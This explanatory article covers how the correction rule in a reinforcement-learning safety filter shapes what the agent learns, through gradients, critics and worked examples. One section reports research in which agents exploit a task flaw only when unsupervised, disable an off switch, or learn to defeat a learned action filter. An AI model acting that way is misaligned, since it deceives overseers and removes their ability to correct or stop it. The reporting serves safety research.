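# How the correction rule in a reinforcement-learning safety layer shapes what the agent learns

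## What a safety layer does and what the learner sees

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller tries an action, observes what happens, receives a number that rates the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that rated well. On a physical machine, the errors can be dangerous. A drone that learns this way will sooner or later try to fly into the ground. Giving dangerous behaviour bad ratings helps, but Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) note in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that standard reinforcement learning still does not guarantee that the controller will respect a limit.

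A safety layer, or safety filter, supplies the missing guarantee by checking every action between the learning program and the machine. The program outputs a proposed action, and the action that reaches the machine is the executed action. If the proposed action is safe, the two are normally the same. If it is unsafe, the layer replaces it with a safe one, and that time step counts as an intervention.

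Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, gave a single description that covers the many safety-layer mechanisms, and later authors have kept its outline. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, list three parts: a monitor that decides whether a proposal preserves safety, a fallback policy that can hold the system in a safe region, and an intervention scheme that overrides the proposals the monitor flags. The system stays safe indefinitely if it starts in that region and the filter rejects every proposal that fails the check. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, observe that most research goes into the monitor and the fallback, and comparatively little into the intervention. That may be reasonable for a finished controller, but when a controller is still learning,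 the intervention determines what happens after an unsafe proposal, and therefore what the controller can learn from it.

### The learning problem

At each time step the controller reads the state s, a list of numbers that describes the system: positions, speeds, angles. It outputs an action a, which in continuous control is another short list of numbers, such as motor torques. The system moves to a next state s′, and the learner receives a reward r. The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, with later ones counting for less:

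g = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. A deterministic policy μ outputs one action per state, while a stochastic policy π outputs a probability distribution, commonly a normal distribution with a centre and a spread, and the action is a random draw from it. In modern systems the policy is a neural network with weights θ, and training adjusts θ to increase the expected return, J.

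Most algorithms for continuous control train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It learns only from records of the form (s, a, r, s′). For each record, the algorithm moves q(s, a) towards r + γq(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. When a safety layer changes the policy's proposed action, what the critic learns therefore depends on whether the record contains the proposed action or the corrected one.

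How should θ move? The reward function and the system's dynamics are usually unknown to the learner, so it cannot simply differentiate J. The policy gradient theorem gets round this with an expression that the learner can estimate from data, and it comes in two forms. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, set them side by side. For a deterministic policy,

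∇θ J = E[ ∇θ μ(s) · ∇ₐ q(s, a) ], evaluated at a = μ(s).

The second factor is the critic's gradient in the action: the direction in which a small change of action would raise the estimated return. The first factor translates that direction into changes of the weights. If the critic's estimate rises as the steering angle shrinks, the update shrinks the steering angle. For a stochastic policy,

∇θ J = E[ Ψ(s, a) · ∇θ log π(a | s) ].

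Ψ stands for the value of the drawn action. It may be the critic's estimate or, more often, the advantage, which is that estimate minus the average for the state. The other factor, the gradient of the log-probability, points towards weights that make the drawn action more probable. For a normal distribution with centre m and standard deviation σ, the gradient with respect to the centre is (a − m)/σ², where a is the drawn action. When Ψ is the advantage, an action above the centre therefore moves the centre up if it did better than average and down if it did worse.

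The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the stochastic form becomes the deterministic one as the noise in the policy shrinks to zero. In practice, the two forms place different demands on the data. The deterministic form needs a critic with a meaningful slope at the proposed action. It also needs added noise, because a deterministic policy tries nothing new by itself. Training is therefore off-policy, meaning that it uses actions from a source other than the current policy. DDPG and TD3 are the standard algorithms for this form. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the most familiar algorithm that uses the stochastic form, is on-policy, meaning that it needs actions drawn from the current policy and the probabilities the policy gave them. Soft actor-critic (SAC) draws its actions at random but follows the critic's slope at the drawn action. A safety layer can interfere with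 the slope, the probabilities, or both.

### The safe action set

A safety requirement usually starts as a set of permitted states, such as staying on the track or below a certain speed. But a permitted state may not be safe. A car one metre from a wall at full speed has broken no rule yet, but the driver can no longer prevent a crash. The safety check therefore has to cover more than the next step. The safe action set contains the actions that, in the current state, keep the system able to stay safe from then on. It is based on a control-invariant set of states, where every state has at least one action that keeps the system within the set.

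Schoellig and colleagues compare the main ways to find such a set. Before the system runs, reachability analysis works backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which the system can still avoid them. This gives very nearly the largest safe set, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A control barrier function b is a function of the state that is zero or positive throughout a safe set, and each step must satisfy b(s′) − b(s) ≥ −α(b(s)), where α is increasing, α(0) = 0 and α(x) ≤ x. This lets b shrink but never drop below zero. Barrier functions need less computation than reachability analysis, but they are hard to construct for nonlinear systems and generally certify only part of the largest safe set. In predictive control, a solver looks at every step for a short plan that begins with the proposed action and ends in a small region already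 known to be safe. The action passes if such a plan exists, so there is no need to compute a large set.

A safety layer works with the actions it can certify as safe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes these provably safe actions from the larger set of actions that are in fact safe. A sound check never passes an unsafe action, though it may reject a safe one. This guarantee requires a model that covers everything relevant the real system might do, including its response to disturbances.

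### The correction rules

A correction rule is a function Φ that takes the state and a proposed action and returns the executed action, Φ(s, a), which must lie in the safe action set. That requirement leaves a great deal of freedom. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, would also like Φ to be smooth, to respond to every small change in the proposal, to intervene rarely and to compute quickly. Neither of the two rules they analyse, in its original form, has all of these properties. Four families of rules, and replacement by a fallback, cover most of what people use:

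- Euclidean projection executes the safe action at the smallest straight-line distance from the proposal, and leaves safe proposals alone. Many unsafe proposals can share one nearest safe action, an effect that Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing.
- An optimization-based filter also searches for an action close to the proposal, under constraints that come from a model of how the system moves: a barrier condition on the next step, or a whole predicted plan. When its constraints describe exactly the safe action set and it measures closeness as straight-line distance, its answer is the Euclidean projection.
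- Invertible remapping squeezes the whole action space onto the safe action set, one to one, so that every proposal has an executed action of its own. Krasowski and colleagues do this by rescaling each coordinate separately, while the ray mask of Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, pulls each proposal along a straight line towards the centre of the safe set.
- Resampling draws from the policy again until a safe action comes up. The executed actions then follow the policy's own distribution with the unsafe part cut off and the rest scaled up to a total probability of one, a distribution that Stolz and colleagues also build directly, under the name of distributional mask.
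- Fallback replacement executes the proposal if its safety margin is large enough, and otherwise executes whatever a prepared safe controller prescribes for the current state. In its usual form the size and direction of the rejected proposal have no influence on the result.

Replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one changes the proposed action as little as possible. That is a good reason to use this rule when the proposals come from a human operator or a finished controller, whose commands should be followed as closely as safety allows. It is a weaker reason when they come from a policy that is still learning. Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, point out that a learner can adjust its proposals to whatever the rule does with them, so nothing inherent in the problem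 requires the closest point. One alternative they test, α-projection, moves an unsafe proposal towards an interior point of the safe set and stops at the boundary, usually at a point other than the nearest one.

### A running example

A small case with two numbers makes the differences concrete. The action is a pair (a₁, a₂), with each number between −1 and 1. An action is safe if a₁ ≤ 0.2. The policy proposes (0.8, −0.4), which is unsafe, and the reward is

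r = −a₁² − (a₂ − 0.5)².

The best possible action is therefore (0, 0.5), which is safe. Safety and reward do not conflict here, so the constraint cannot be the reason a policy keeps proposing bad actions.

For example, a slow vehicle might be 0.2 away from a wall. In one step, it moves a₁ towards the wall and a₂ along it. A barrier function for this vehicle is its distance from the wall, b, which is 0.2 now and 0.2 − a₁ after the step. With the most permissive choice, α(x) = x, the barrier condition becomes a₁ ≤ 0.2, which is the safe set above. A more cautious choice, α(x) = x/2, tightens the condition to a₁ ≤ 0.1.

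Projection needs to correct only the first coordinate, so it executes (0.2, −0.4). The optimization-based filter executes the same action under the permissive barrier and (0.1, −0.4) under the cautious one.

The remappings depend on the whole range of actions. Coordinate rescaling maps the interval from −1 to 1 onto the interval from −1 to 0.2, multiplying lengths by 0.6. The proposed 0.8 is 1.8 above the lower end, so it moves to 1.08 above it, at 0.08. (Krasowski and colleagues state their formula for boxes that share a centre. These two do not, but the map is still one to one.) The ray mask starts from the centre of the safe box, (−0.4, 0). In the direction of the proposal, the edge of the safe box is about 0.43 times as far from this centre as the edge of the full box. The mask multiplies the proposal's offset from the centre by that factor, which gives about (0.11, −0.17).

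Resampling can return different actions for the same proposal. Suppose the policy is a normal distribution centred on the proposal, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each coordinate, and ignore the outer limits of the box. A safe draw then has to fall at least two standard deviations below the centre in a₁. About one draw in 44 does, and the a₁ that passes averages about 0.09. For the fallback, suppose the prepared controller stops the vehicle.

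| Correction rule | Executed when the policy proposes (0.8, −0.4) | Executed when the policy proposes (0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean projection | (0.2, −0.4) | (0, 0.5) |
| Optimization-based filter, a₁ ≤ 0.2 | (0.2, −0.4) | (0, 0.5) |
| Optimization-based filter, a₁ ≤ 0.1 | (0.1, −0.4) | (0, 0.5) |
| Invertible remapping, by coordinate | (0.08, −0.4) | (−0.4, 0.5) |
| Invertible remapping, ray mask | (0.11, −0.17) | (−0.10, 0.38) |
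| Resampling | random; on average about (0.09, −0.4) | (0, 0.5) |
| Fallback controller (stop) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.5) |

Under either remapping, the safety layer replaces the best action when the policy proposes it, even though that action is already safe (right-hand column). The policy has to learn which other proposal leads to the best action.

### Equal safety and unequal learning

Every action in the table is safe, but experiments suggest that the choice among them still matters. Krasowski and colleagues trained controllers for an inverted pendulum and a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor under several kinds of correction. All of them kept the system safe, as the theory predicts, but the learning results differed. Averaged over five learning algorithms, the best was action replacement, a category that substitutes a random safe action or a failsafe one for an unsafe proposal without trying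 to stay close to it. Two stabilization tasks are limited evidence for a ranking, but they are enough to show that a safety guarantee does not determine how well the agent learns.

Cao and colleagues argue that replacement by a fallback in particular can hinder learning. Once the fallback takes over, the executed action no longer depends on the policy, so the learner gets little indication of how to change its proposals to avoid the next intervention. This seems to conflict with the benchmark result, and the two may be compatible only because "replacement" includes random safe actions, which at least add variety to the data.

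The damage may be temporary. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) presents a theorem, with supporting experiments, that training under a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower the performance the agent eventually reaches. The paper does not establish how quickly the agent reaches that performance. A filter may speed up learning. In a cart-and-pole demonstration by Schoellig and colleagues, an agent with a barrier-function filter reached high returns after fewer interactions than one without. Walter and colleagues warn that if the layer is added only after training, the agent may have settled on a policy that needs unsafe actions, and may then perform poorly or fail once the layer forbids them.

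The theorem concerns the combined return of the policy and filter, in the long run and with a permissive filter. In practice, training stops after a finite number of steps, and filters are often cautious. The policy and filter can also perform well together despite filter reliance, in which the policy's proposed actions would be unsafe or useless without the layer. So even when two correction rules are equally safe, anyone choosing between them needs to know what policy the agent learns under each.

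## Deciding whether the correction belongs to the environment or to the policy

Before choosing a correction rule, a designer has to decide which action to credit with the outcome. In the running example, the policy proposes (0.8, −0.4), projection changes it to (0.2, −0.4) before execution, and the reward is −0.85. The learner can attach that reward to the proposed action or to the executed one. Both choices can lead to correct training, but each needs its own critic and its own gradient. Code that mixes the two will run without an error message and may push the policy in the wrong direction.

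### Two ways to record a corrected action

Environment-side training treats the filter as part of the environment. The learner stores the record (s, a, r, s′) with the proposed action a, so the critic estimates the return from proposing a and letting the filter correct it if needed. The critic's target also uses the policy's next proposed action, before any correction. The policy gradient has the same form as it would without a filter, because the filter is just another unknown part of the environment's dynamics. Markgraf and colleagues note that this leaves the learning algorithm and any guarantees it had unchanged. The filter can be a black box, since training doesn't require differentiating through it.

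In policy-side training, the correction is the last layer of the policy. Write ã = Φ(s, a) for the executed action. The learner stores (s, ã, r, s′), and the critic gets data on safe actions only. The next action in the critic's target must then go through the filter too. For a deterministic policy, the gradient must also pass through the correction:

∇θ J = E[ ∇θ μ(s) · ∇ₐ Φ(s, a) · ∇q(s, ã) ], with a = μ(s).

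The last factor is the critic's slope at the executed action. The middle factor is the correction Jacobian, which measures how the executed action changes when the proposal changes slightly. For projection, software can compute this Jacobian by differentiating the projection problem's optimality conditions. Cao and colleagues warn that if the rule is not differentiable, the filter blocks the gradient from reaching the policy.

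| | Environment-side | Policy-side |
|---|---|---|
| Action in the record | proposed, a | executed, ã |
| Critic | q(s, a), for all proposals | q(s, ã), for safe actions |
| Critic's target | r + γq(s′, a′) | r + γq(s′, Φ(s′, a′)) |
| Deterministic gradient | critic's slope at a | critic's slope at ã, times the correction Jacobian |
| Stochastic gradient | log-probability of a | log-probability of a |

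Of the 21 general-purpose methods that Krasowski and colleagues tabulate in their survey, 15 store the proposal, six of them with a penalty for unsafe proposals, and only two store the executed action. They suggest that storing the executed action suits off-policy algorithms better, since these can learn from actions the current policy did not choose, and that on-policy algorithms should store the proposal. They also warn against storing the executed action under a continuous remapping, which changes safe proposals as well as unsafe ones.

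### The log-probability belongs to the proposal

Under projection, the executed action has no usable log-probability. The last row of the table may look like a mistake because policy-side training that credits the executed action would normally use that log-probability in its gradient. With the policy centred on (0.8, −0.4) and a standard deviation of 0.3, about 98% of the draws are unsafe, and projection moves all of them onto the line a₁ = 0.2. A line has zero area, so the executed actions on it have no ordinary probability density to differentiate.

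Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, proved that the learner can do without it. An unbiased gradient is

∇θ J = E[ A(s, ã) · ∇θ log π(a | s) ],

where A is the advantage of the executed action under the filtered policy, and a is the original draw. A short derivation in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) explains why this works for other filters too. The log-probability of a whole trajectory is a sum:

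log p(s₀) + Σ [ log π(a | s) + log G(ã | s, a) + log p(s′ | s, ã) ].

Here G is the filter, written as the probability of executing ã when the policy proposes a. Only log π(a | s) contains the weights θ, so the terms for the filter and the system's response have zero gradient.

The argument fails if the correction rule depends on θ. Resampling depends on θ because it draws the replacement action from the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes the resulting mismatch between the policy that acts and the policy the algorithm updates. Gros and colleagues point out that a predictive-control filter can have the same problem if its objective refers to the policy's future behaviour.

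Evaluating the policy's log-probability at the executed action is an error. In the running example, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the centre's first coordinate would then be (0.2 − 0.8)/0.09 ≈ −6.7 for every unsafe draw, whatever the policy proposed. The average reward is about −0.94, so multiplying each reward by this factor gives an average push of about +6.3, which drives the centre further into the unsafe region. Adding 2 to every reward doesn't change which actions are better, but it changes the average push to about −7.1, in the opposite direction. The correct gradient is about −0.004 in both cases, because small changes to the first coordinate almost never affect what the filter executes. Using the advantage instead of the raw reward makes the false pushes nearly cancel on average in this example, but each one is still large, so a draw that did well because of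 its second coordinate will also move the centre's first coordinate.

PPO requires the same care, because it weights each record by the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. *FAITH* (2026), a method for high-dimensional systems such as humanoid robots, evaluates these ratios at the proposed actions and combines them with the filtered system's returns. The filter also learns during training, but its weights stay fixed during each policy update, so it does not depend on θ while the algorithm computes the gradient. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) combines the two routes by training with PPO and adding a loss whose gradient passes back through the filter, so that the policy learns to propose actions that need less correction.

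With a deterministic policy, a different mistake is to use the critic's slope at the executed action without multiplying by the projection's Jacobian. Gros and colleagues show that this generally gives a biased gradient. Counting only the immediate reward, the slope at (0.2, −0.4) is (−0.4, 1.8), and the Jacobian of this projection sets the first component to zero, leaving (0, 1.8). Omitting the Jacobian happens to be useful here, because the −0.4 moves the proposal towards the safe set. But (−0.4, 1.8) is not the gradient of the filtered return, which stays the same when a₁ moves from 0.8 to 0.79.

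Some safety layers take control from the policy based on the state, before the policy has proposed an action. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) studies walking robots with a recovery controller that takes over whenever the robot leaves a prescribed region. The policy chooses no actions during recovery, so the log-probability terms for those steps should be dropped from the gradient, while their rewards still count towards the return. The usual alternative, importance sampling, reweights each step by the ratio of the two controllers' probabilities. It does not work for a deterministic recovery controller, which has no probability density to put in the ratio.

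In simulations of the four-legged Ant robot, where 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall, the full method, which leaves recovery steps out of the gradient, reached the success threshold in all ten runs. A version that kept those steps reached it in only two. Leaving them out is right only when the state alone decides the handover. If the filter reacts to the action the policy proposes, the policy's choice influenced what happened, so its log-probability has to stay in the gradient.

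### Projection and Q-learning

Q-learning has no separate policy network. It learns the value q(s, a) of each action, assuming the best behaviour afterwards, and picks the action with the highest value. Gros and colleagues show that if a projection is added, the agent may not take the best safe action. The filter lets only safe actions through, so the learned values can be accurate only for those. The highest value may still belong to an unsafe action, and projection then executes the safe action nearest to it, even if another safe action is better.

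Suppose the two numbers are the speeds of a vehicle's two wheels, the filter again requires a₁ ≤ 0.2, and the values in the current state are

q = −(a₁ − 0.6)² − 4(a₂ − a₁)².

The vehicle should move at speed 0.6, and it is penalized heavily if its wheels turn at different speeds. The best action overall is (0.6, 0.6), which is unsafe. Projection slows only the first wheel and executes (0.2, 0.6), which has a value of −0.80. The best safe action, (0.2, 0.2), slows both wheels and has a value of −0.16. Q-learning has estimated every value correctly here, so the loss comes entirely from the projection.

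As a remedy, Gros and colleagues propose searching for the highest value among the safe actions only, both when acting and when computing the target r + γ max q(s′, a′). If the values are right on the safe actions, this gives the optimal safe policy. But it replaces a projection, often an easy optimization problem, with a search over a learned function that may have many local peaks.

Environment-side training also avoids the problem. If the learner stores proposals, each one gets the value of the action it leads to, which is −0.80 for (0.6, 0.6) and −0.16 for (0.6, 0.2). The highest-valued proposal now leads to the best safe action. This may be what Krasowski and colleagues mean when they say Gros and colleagues found that Q-learning needs no change if the learner stores the proposal. But Gros and colleagues do not make that argument in their paper. They call projection generally disruptive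 for Q-learning and recommend the restricted search.

### How different algorithms respond to the same override

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, asked the same question for overrides of any kind, including human interruptions and hardware damage. They studied small problems with discrete actions, in which the algorithms record the executed action. Three of their four main algorithms differ only in how they value the next state. Q-learning uses the action with the highest value, Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the policy without the override, and Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the system executed next. The fourth, an evolution strategy, tries variations of the whole policy and keeps those that collect more reward.

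One of their test problems models a supervisor who checks the agent in simulation. The agent first chooses to work in the simulation or in reality. Doing the task as intended earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the task earns one point more in either. If the agent chooses reality, the supervisor first runs the agent's policy in the simulation and aborts the real task if the policy exploits the flaw there. The agent loses 3 points when the task is aborted. Two other problems involve an off switch that the agent can disable and a bottle of whisky that makes its later actions mostly random.

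| Algorithm | Supervised task | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | chooses reality, exploits in both, gets aborted | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | chooses reality, exploits in both, gets aborted | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | chooses the simulation and exploits there | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | chooses reality, behaves honestly in the simulation, exploits in reality | yes | no |

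All 100 training runs of each algorithm on the supervised task ended with the behaviour in the table. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, when they converge, learn the policy that would be best if there were no override. Empirical Sarsa takes account of overrides in later steps but ignores the one that applies to the current action, so it steers towards states with less supervision. The evolution strategy maximizes the reward it actually receives, so it adapts to the override in whatever ways increase that reward. The distinction between on-policy and off-policy algorithms, which earlier work used to explain such differences, does not explain these results, because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning, which is off-policy.

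In an additional experiment, the override favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, did worse than all four, ending with an expected reward of −0.54, compared with 0.55 for the evolution strategy. The authors leave the explanation open. A likely cause is that REINFORCE evaluated the policy's log-probability at executed actions, as in the error described above.

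The paper's most useful observation for safety layers is that the designer can choose how the learner responds to overrides. If the learner records the action it chose before the override, the override becomes part of how the environment responds, and even Q-learning takes it into account. This works if the override depends only on what the policy does in the current state, as with a filter that checks each proposed action, but not if a supervisor bases the override on the policy's behaviour in other states.

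Ignoring the override can help when the filter will be absent after training, because the policy learns no reason to rely on it. But the convergence proof for Q-learning requires the system to execute every action in every state repeatedly, and a strict safety filter blocks the unsafe ones, so their values remain guesses. Accounting for the override is also risky, because a policy trained to maximize filtered reward may find the filter's mistakes. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter.

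### When the two routes give the same result

For a projection onto a convex safe action set, Markgraf and colleagues prove that environment-side and policy-side training have the same optimal value in every state. In both, the policy proposes an action, the filter corrects it, and the system responds. They differ only in whether the correction counts as part of the policy or part of the environment. Any safe policy also has an environment-side counterpart, since every safe action results from at least one proposal.

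For some algorithms the agreement is complete. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) uses a stochastic policy and a critic v(s) that estimates the value of the state alone. It computes the advantage from a series of terms of the form

δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s).

This expression contains no action, so it doesn't matter which action the learner stored. The other factor in the gradient is the log-probability of the proposal on both routes. Markgraf and colleagues conclude that, from the same starting weights and with the same settings, every update is identical. The routes then differ only in how they are described. Their proof does not cover PPO, but PPO usually computes its advantages in the same way, and the argument should carry over if the probability ratios use the proposals.

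The equivalence no longer holds when the critic takes an action as input. With a deterministic policy, as in TD3, environment-side training follows the slope of a critic defined over all proposals, while policy-side training follows the slope at the executed action, multiplied by the Jacobian. The two methods can lead to different policies, and they did in experiments by Markgraf and colleagues. SAC also follows the critic's slope with respect to the action, so the A2C result gives no reason to expect the two methods to agree under SAC.

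### A filter that costs nothing in the long run

The long-run guarantee in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* requires a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe proposed action with a safe one and leaves safe ones unchanged. "Safe" here refers to the largest possible safe set, not just the part that a cautious filter can certify. The guarantee also assumes that training starts inside this set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the system nor the filter changes over time.

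The core of the proof is one equation. In each state, the best that the learner can do by choosing among all proposals equals the best it could do by choosing directly among the safe actions:

max over all a of { r(s, Φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] } = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

V(s′) is the value of the next state, which on the left side of the equation results from executing Φ(s, a). The two sides are equal because the filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. Applying the equation repeatedly shows that the filtered problem has the same optimal value as the original problem with a strict safety requirement. A policy within ε of the optimum during filtered training is therefore within ε of the best safe policy, as long as the same filter stays in place at deployment.

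The proof does not depend on the distance between the proposal and the executed action, so projection and a fallback controller give the same optimum if both let every safe action through. An invertible remapping is not a perfect filter, because it changes safe proposals, but it can still produce every safe action, and the equation holds for it too. A cautious filter excludes some safe actions and loses whatever they would have added. The tighter limit a₁ ≤ 0.1 does not lower the best value in the first running example, because the best action is (0, 0.5), but in the wheel example it lowers the best value from −0.16 to −0.25.

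The accompanying experiments used a simulated car from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a target without hitting pillars or a wall, and in the Circle task, drive fast along a circle inside a wall. The experiments trained SAC with two versions of a fallback filter, using five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. One version accepted a proposed action if a learned safety value was high enough. The other simulated the action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted it if the car reached a safe stop.

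The simulating filter had no safety violations in any run. The filter with the learned value had some, but fewer than CPO, a method that only limits expected violations, or SAC without a filter. The final return with either filter matched or exceeded that of both baselines.

These results fit the theorem but are not a strict test of it. Neither filter was perfect, and the best possible safe return was unknown, so the comparison was with other learned policies. On Circle, the simulating filter led to a clearly higher return than the other filter, so the choice between two imperfect filters can still matter. Safety during task training also required training the fallback policy and its safety value beforehand, which took two million simulator steps, twenty times the budget for Goal. The same filter can serve many tasks, which may justify this additional training.

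### What the theorems leave open

These results don't predict how fast the policy improves. On Circle, training with the simulating filter took far fewer steps than training without a filter, but on Goal the difference was small. The authors suggest that high rewards on Circle draw the car towards the wall, so the filter prevents a lot of wasted exploration there.

The theorem does not by itself guarantee that training reaches the optimum. If an algorithm is guaranteed to converge, that guarantee also holds for filtered training under the same conditions, such as trying actions widely enough. Q-learning with a table of values has such a guarantee. Neural networks trained by gradient steps generally do not, and can stop at a policy that no small change improves. Two correction rules with the same optimum can have different stopping points of this kind. Projection adds some of its own because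 it removes the part of the gradient that points straight at the boundary.

Many proposals may be optimal once the filter corrects them. In the wheel example with the limit a₁ ≤ 0.2, projection turns every proposal from (0.2, 0.2) to (1, 0.2) into the best safe action, so they all have a filtered value of −0.16. Without the filter, (0.2, 0.2) is still safe and has the same value, but (1, 0.2) is unsafe and has a value of −2.72. Because their filtered rewards are equal, the proposal the learner settles on depends on where training started and how the correction rule shaped the updates.

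## Correcting to the nearest safe action

Euclidean projection changes an unsafe proposal as little as possible, but the executed action doesn't reflect how far outside the safe action set the proposal was. A learner that gets no signal about this distance can keep making the same unsafe proposal indefinitely. This usually doesn't hurt performance when the best action lies outside the safe set, but when the best action lies inside, it can keep the policy from reaching a better safe action nearby.

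### The projection problem

At each step the filter solves an optimization problem:

Φ(s, a) = the ã that minimizes ½‖ã − a‖², subject to ã lying in the safe action set.

Here ‖ã − a‖ is the straight-line distance between the two actions. Squaring and halving it simplifies the derivatives without changing the answer.

Markgraf and colleagues assume that the safe set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. This ensures that only one safe point is nearest to the proposal. Two points could not tie for nearest, because the midpoint between them would also be safe and would be closer to the proposal than either of them, just as the middle of an isosceles triangle's base is closer to the apex than its ends are.

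Designers usually get convexity by replacing a complicated safe set with a simpler convex one inside it, such as a polytope (a shape with flat faces) or an ellipsoid. This keeps the guarantee but excludes some safe actions. For some systems, convexity follows from the model. Walter and colleagues prove it for linearized dynamics when the safe states form a zonotope, a symmetric kind of polytope. If the set is not convex, two safe actions can tie for nearest to the proposed action, and a small change in the proposal can then make the executed action jump.

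### Why many proposals lead to one action

Take a point b on the boundary of the safe set and a direction n that points straight out of the set there. This means that n · (c − b) ≤ 0 for every safe action c, so no safe action lies further along n than b does. Now let the policy propose a = b + tn, a point some way out along that direction, with t > 0. Its squared distance from any safe action c is

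‖b + tn − c‖² = t²‖n‖² − 2t n · (c − b) + ‖c − b‖².

The first term is the same for every c. The second is never negative, because n · (c − b) is zero or less. The third is zero only when c = b. The nearest safe action is therefore b, however large t is. Every proposal along the outward normal leads to the same executed action, and hence to the same reward and distribution of next states, which is called action aliasing.

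In the running example, where an action is safe if a₁ ≤ 0.2, the proposals (0.3, −0.4), (0.8, −0.4) and (1, −0.4) all lead to (0.2, −0.4). Where the boundary is flat or smoothly curved, each point has one outward normal, so the proposals that share an executed action form a line. A corner has a range of outward normals, so the proposals that lead to it fill a region. If the example also requires a₂ ≤ 0.3, every proposal with a₁ ≥ 0.2 and a₂ ≥ 0.3 leads to the corner (0.2, 0.3). Those proposals take up 14% of the action space.

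### The correction Jacobian loses rank

In policy-side training, the gradient passes through the correction Jacobian, which describes how the executed action changes with the proposed one. If moving the proposal in a direction n doesn't change the executed action, the Jacobian maps n to zero. For an action with d coordinates, the Jacobian's rank is then at most d − 1, meaning the executed action can respond in at most d − 1 independent directions.

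For a safe set with flat faces, Gros and colleagues show that the Jacobian is

∇ₐΦ = N Nᵀ.

The columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions parallel to every active constraint. A constraint is active when the executed action sits exactly at its limit and would move closer to the proposal if the limit were relaxed. In *SAGE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write NNᵀ as I − Cᵀ(CCᵀ)⁻¹C, where the rows of C are the normals of the active constraints and are linearly independent. With k such rows, the rank is d − k. Walter and colleagues prove that projection onto a zonotope loses rank for every unsafe proposal at which it is differentiable, excluding borderline cases where the executed action sits at a constraint's limit but relaxing that limit would not move it closer to the proposal.

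The running example has one active constraint, with normal (1, 0), so the Jacobian is diag(0, 1). Multiplying a gradient by this matrix sets the first component to zero and leaves the second unchanged. If the limit on a₂ is also active, the corrected action is at the corner and the Jacobian is zero, so small changes to the proposed action don't change the corrected one.

When a constraint involves several coordinates at once, the Jacobian also makes each executed coordinate depend on the others' proposed values. Li and colleagues study robots that carry a load together, with a filter that checks their joint action. If two such robots must keep the sum of their speeds below 0.2, then C = (1, 1), and the Jacobian has ½ on its diagonal and −½ elsewhere. When one robot raises its proposed speed by 0.1 while the constraint is active, the filter raises that robot's executed speed by 0.05 and lowers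 its partner's by 0.05. The Jacobian removes the direction in which both robots slow down by the same amount, even though that change would end the interventions.

A curved boundary also weakens the signal along the surface. The general formula of Gros and colleagues is N(NᵀHN)⁻¹Nᵀ, where H includes the curvature of the active constraints. For a circular safe set of radius R and a proposal at distance D from the centre, this formula multiplies the signal along the circle by R/D. If the proposal is twice as far from the centre as the boundary is, the agent gets half the usual signal along the circle and none towards the safe set.

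The same problem arises with correction rules that don't use straight-line distance, and outside reinforcement learning. The boundary of a d-dimensional set has only d − 1 dimensions, so any rule that moves all unsafe proposals onto the boundary must lose at least one direction. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, describe this effect in neural networks that output budgets or portfolios under hard limits, and call it gradient saturation. They point out that pulling an infeasible output towards an interior point and stopping at the boundary also loses a direction, the one along the line of the pull. The α-projection that Kasaura and colleagues tested works this way, so it still loses a direction, but a different one. A one-to-one map into the interior of the set avoids the loss.

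### The critic goes flat

Environment-side training never uses the Jacobian, but the same information disappears from its critic. Proposals along one outward normal all have the same outcome, so they also have the same value:

q(s, b + tn) = q(s, b) for every t > 0.

An exact critic therefore has zero slope along the normal. Markgraf and colleagues prove this for the advantage as well.

With exact critics, the two routes give the same gradient for a deterministic policy. The environment-side value of a proposal equals the policy-side value of the action it leads to, q(s, Φ(s, a)). Differentiating this with respect to a gives the policy-side critic's slope multiplied by the Jacobian of Φ. Any practical difference between the routes must therefore come from critic errors.

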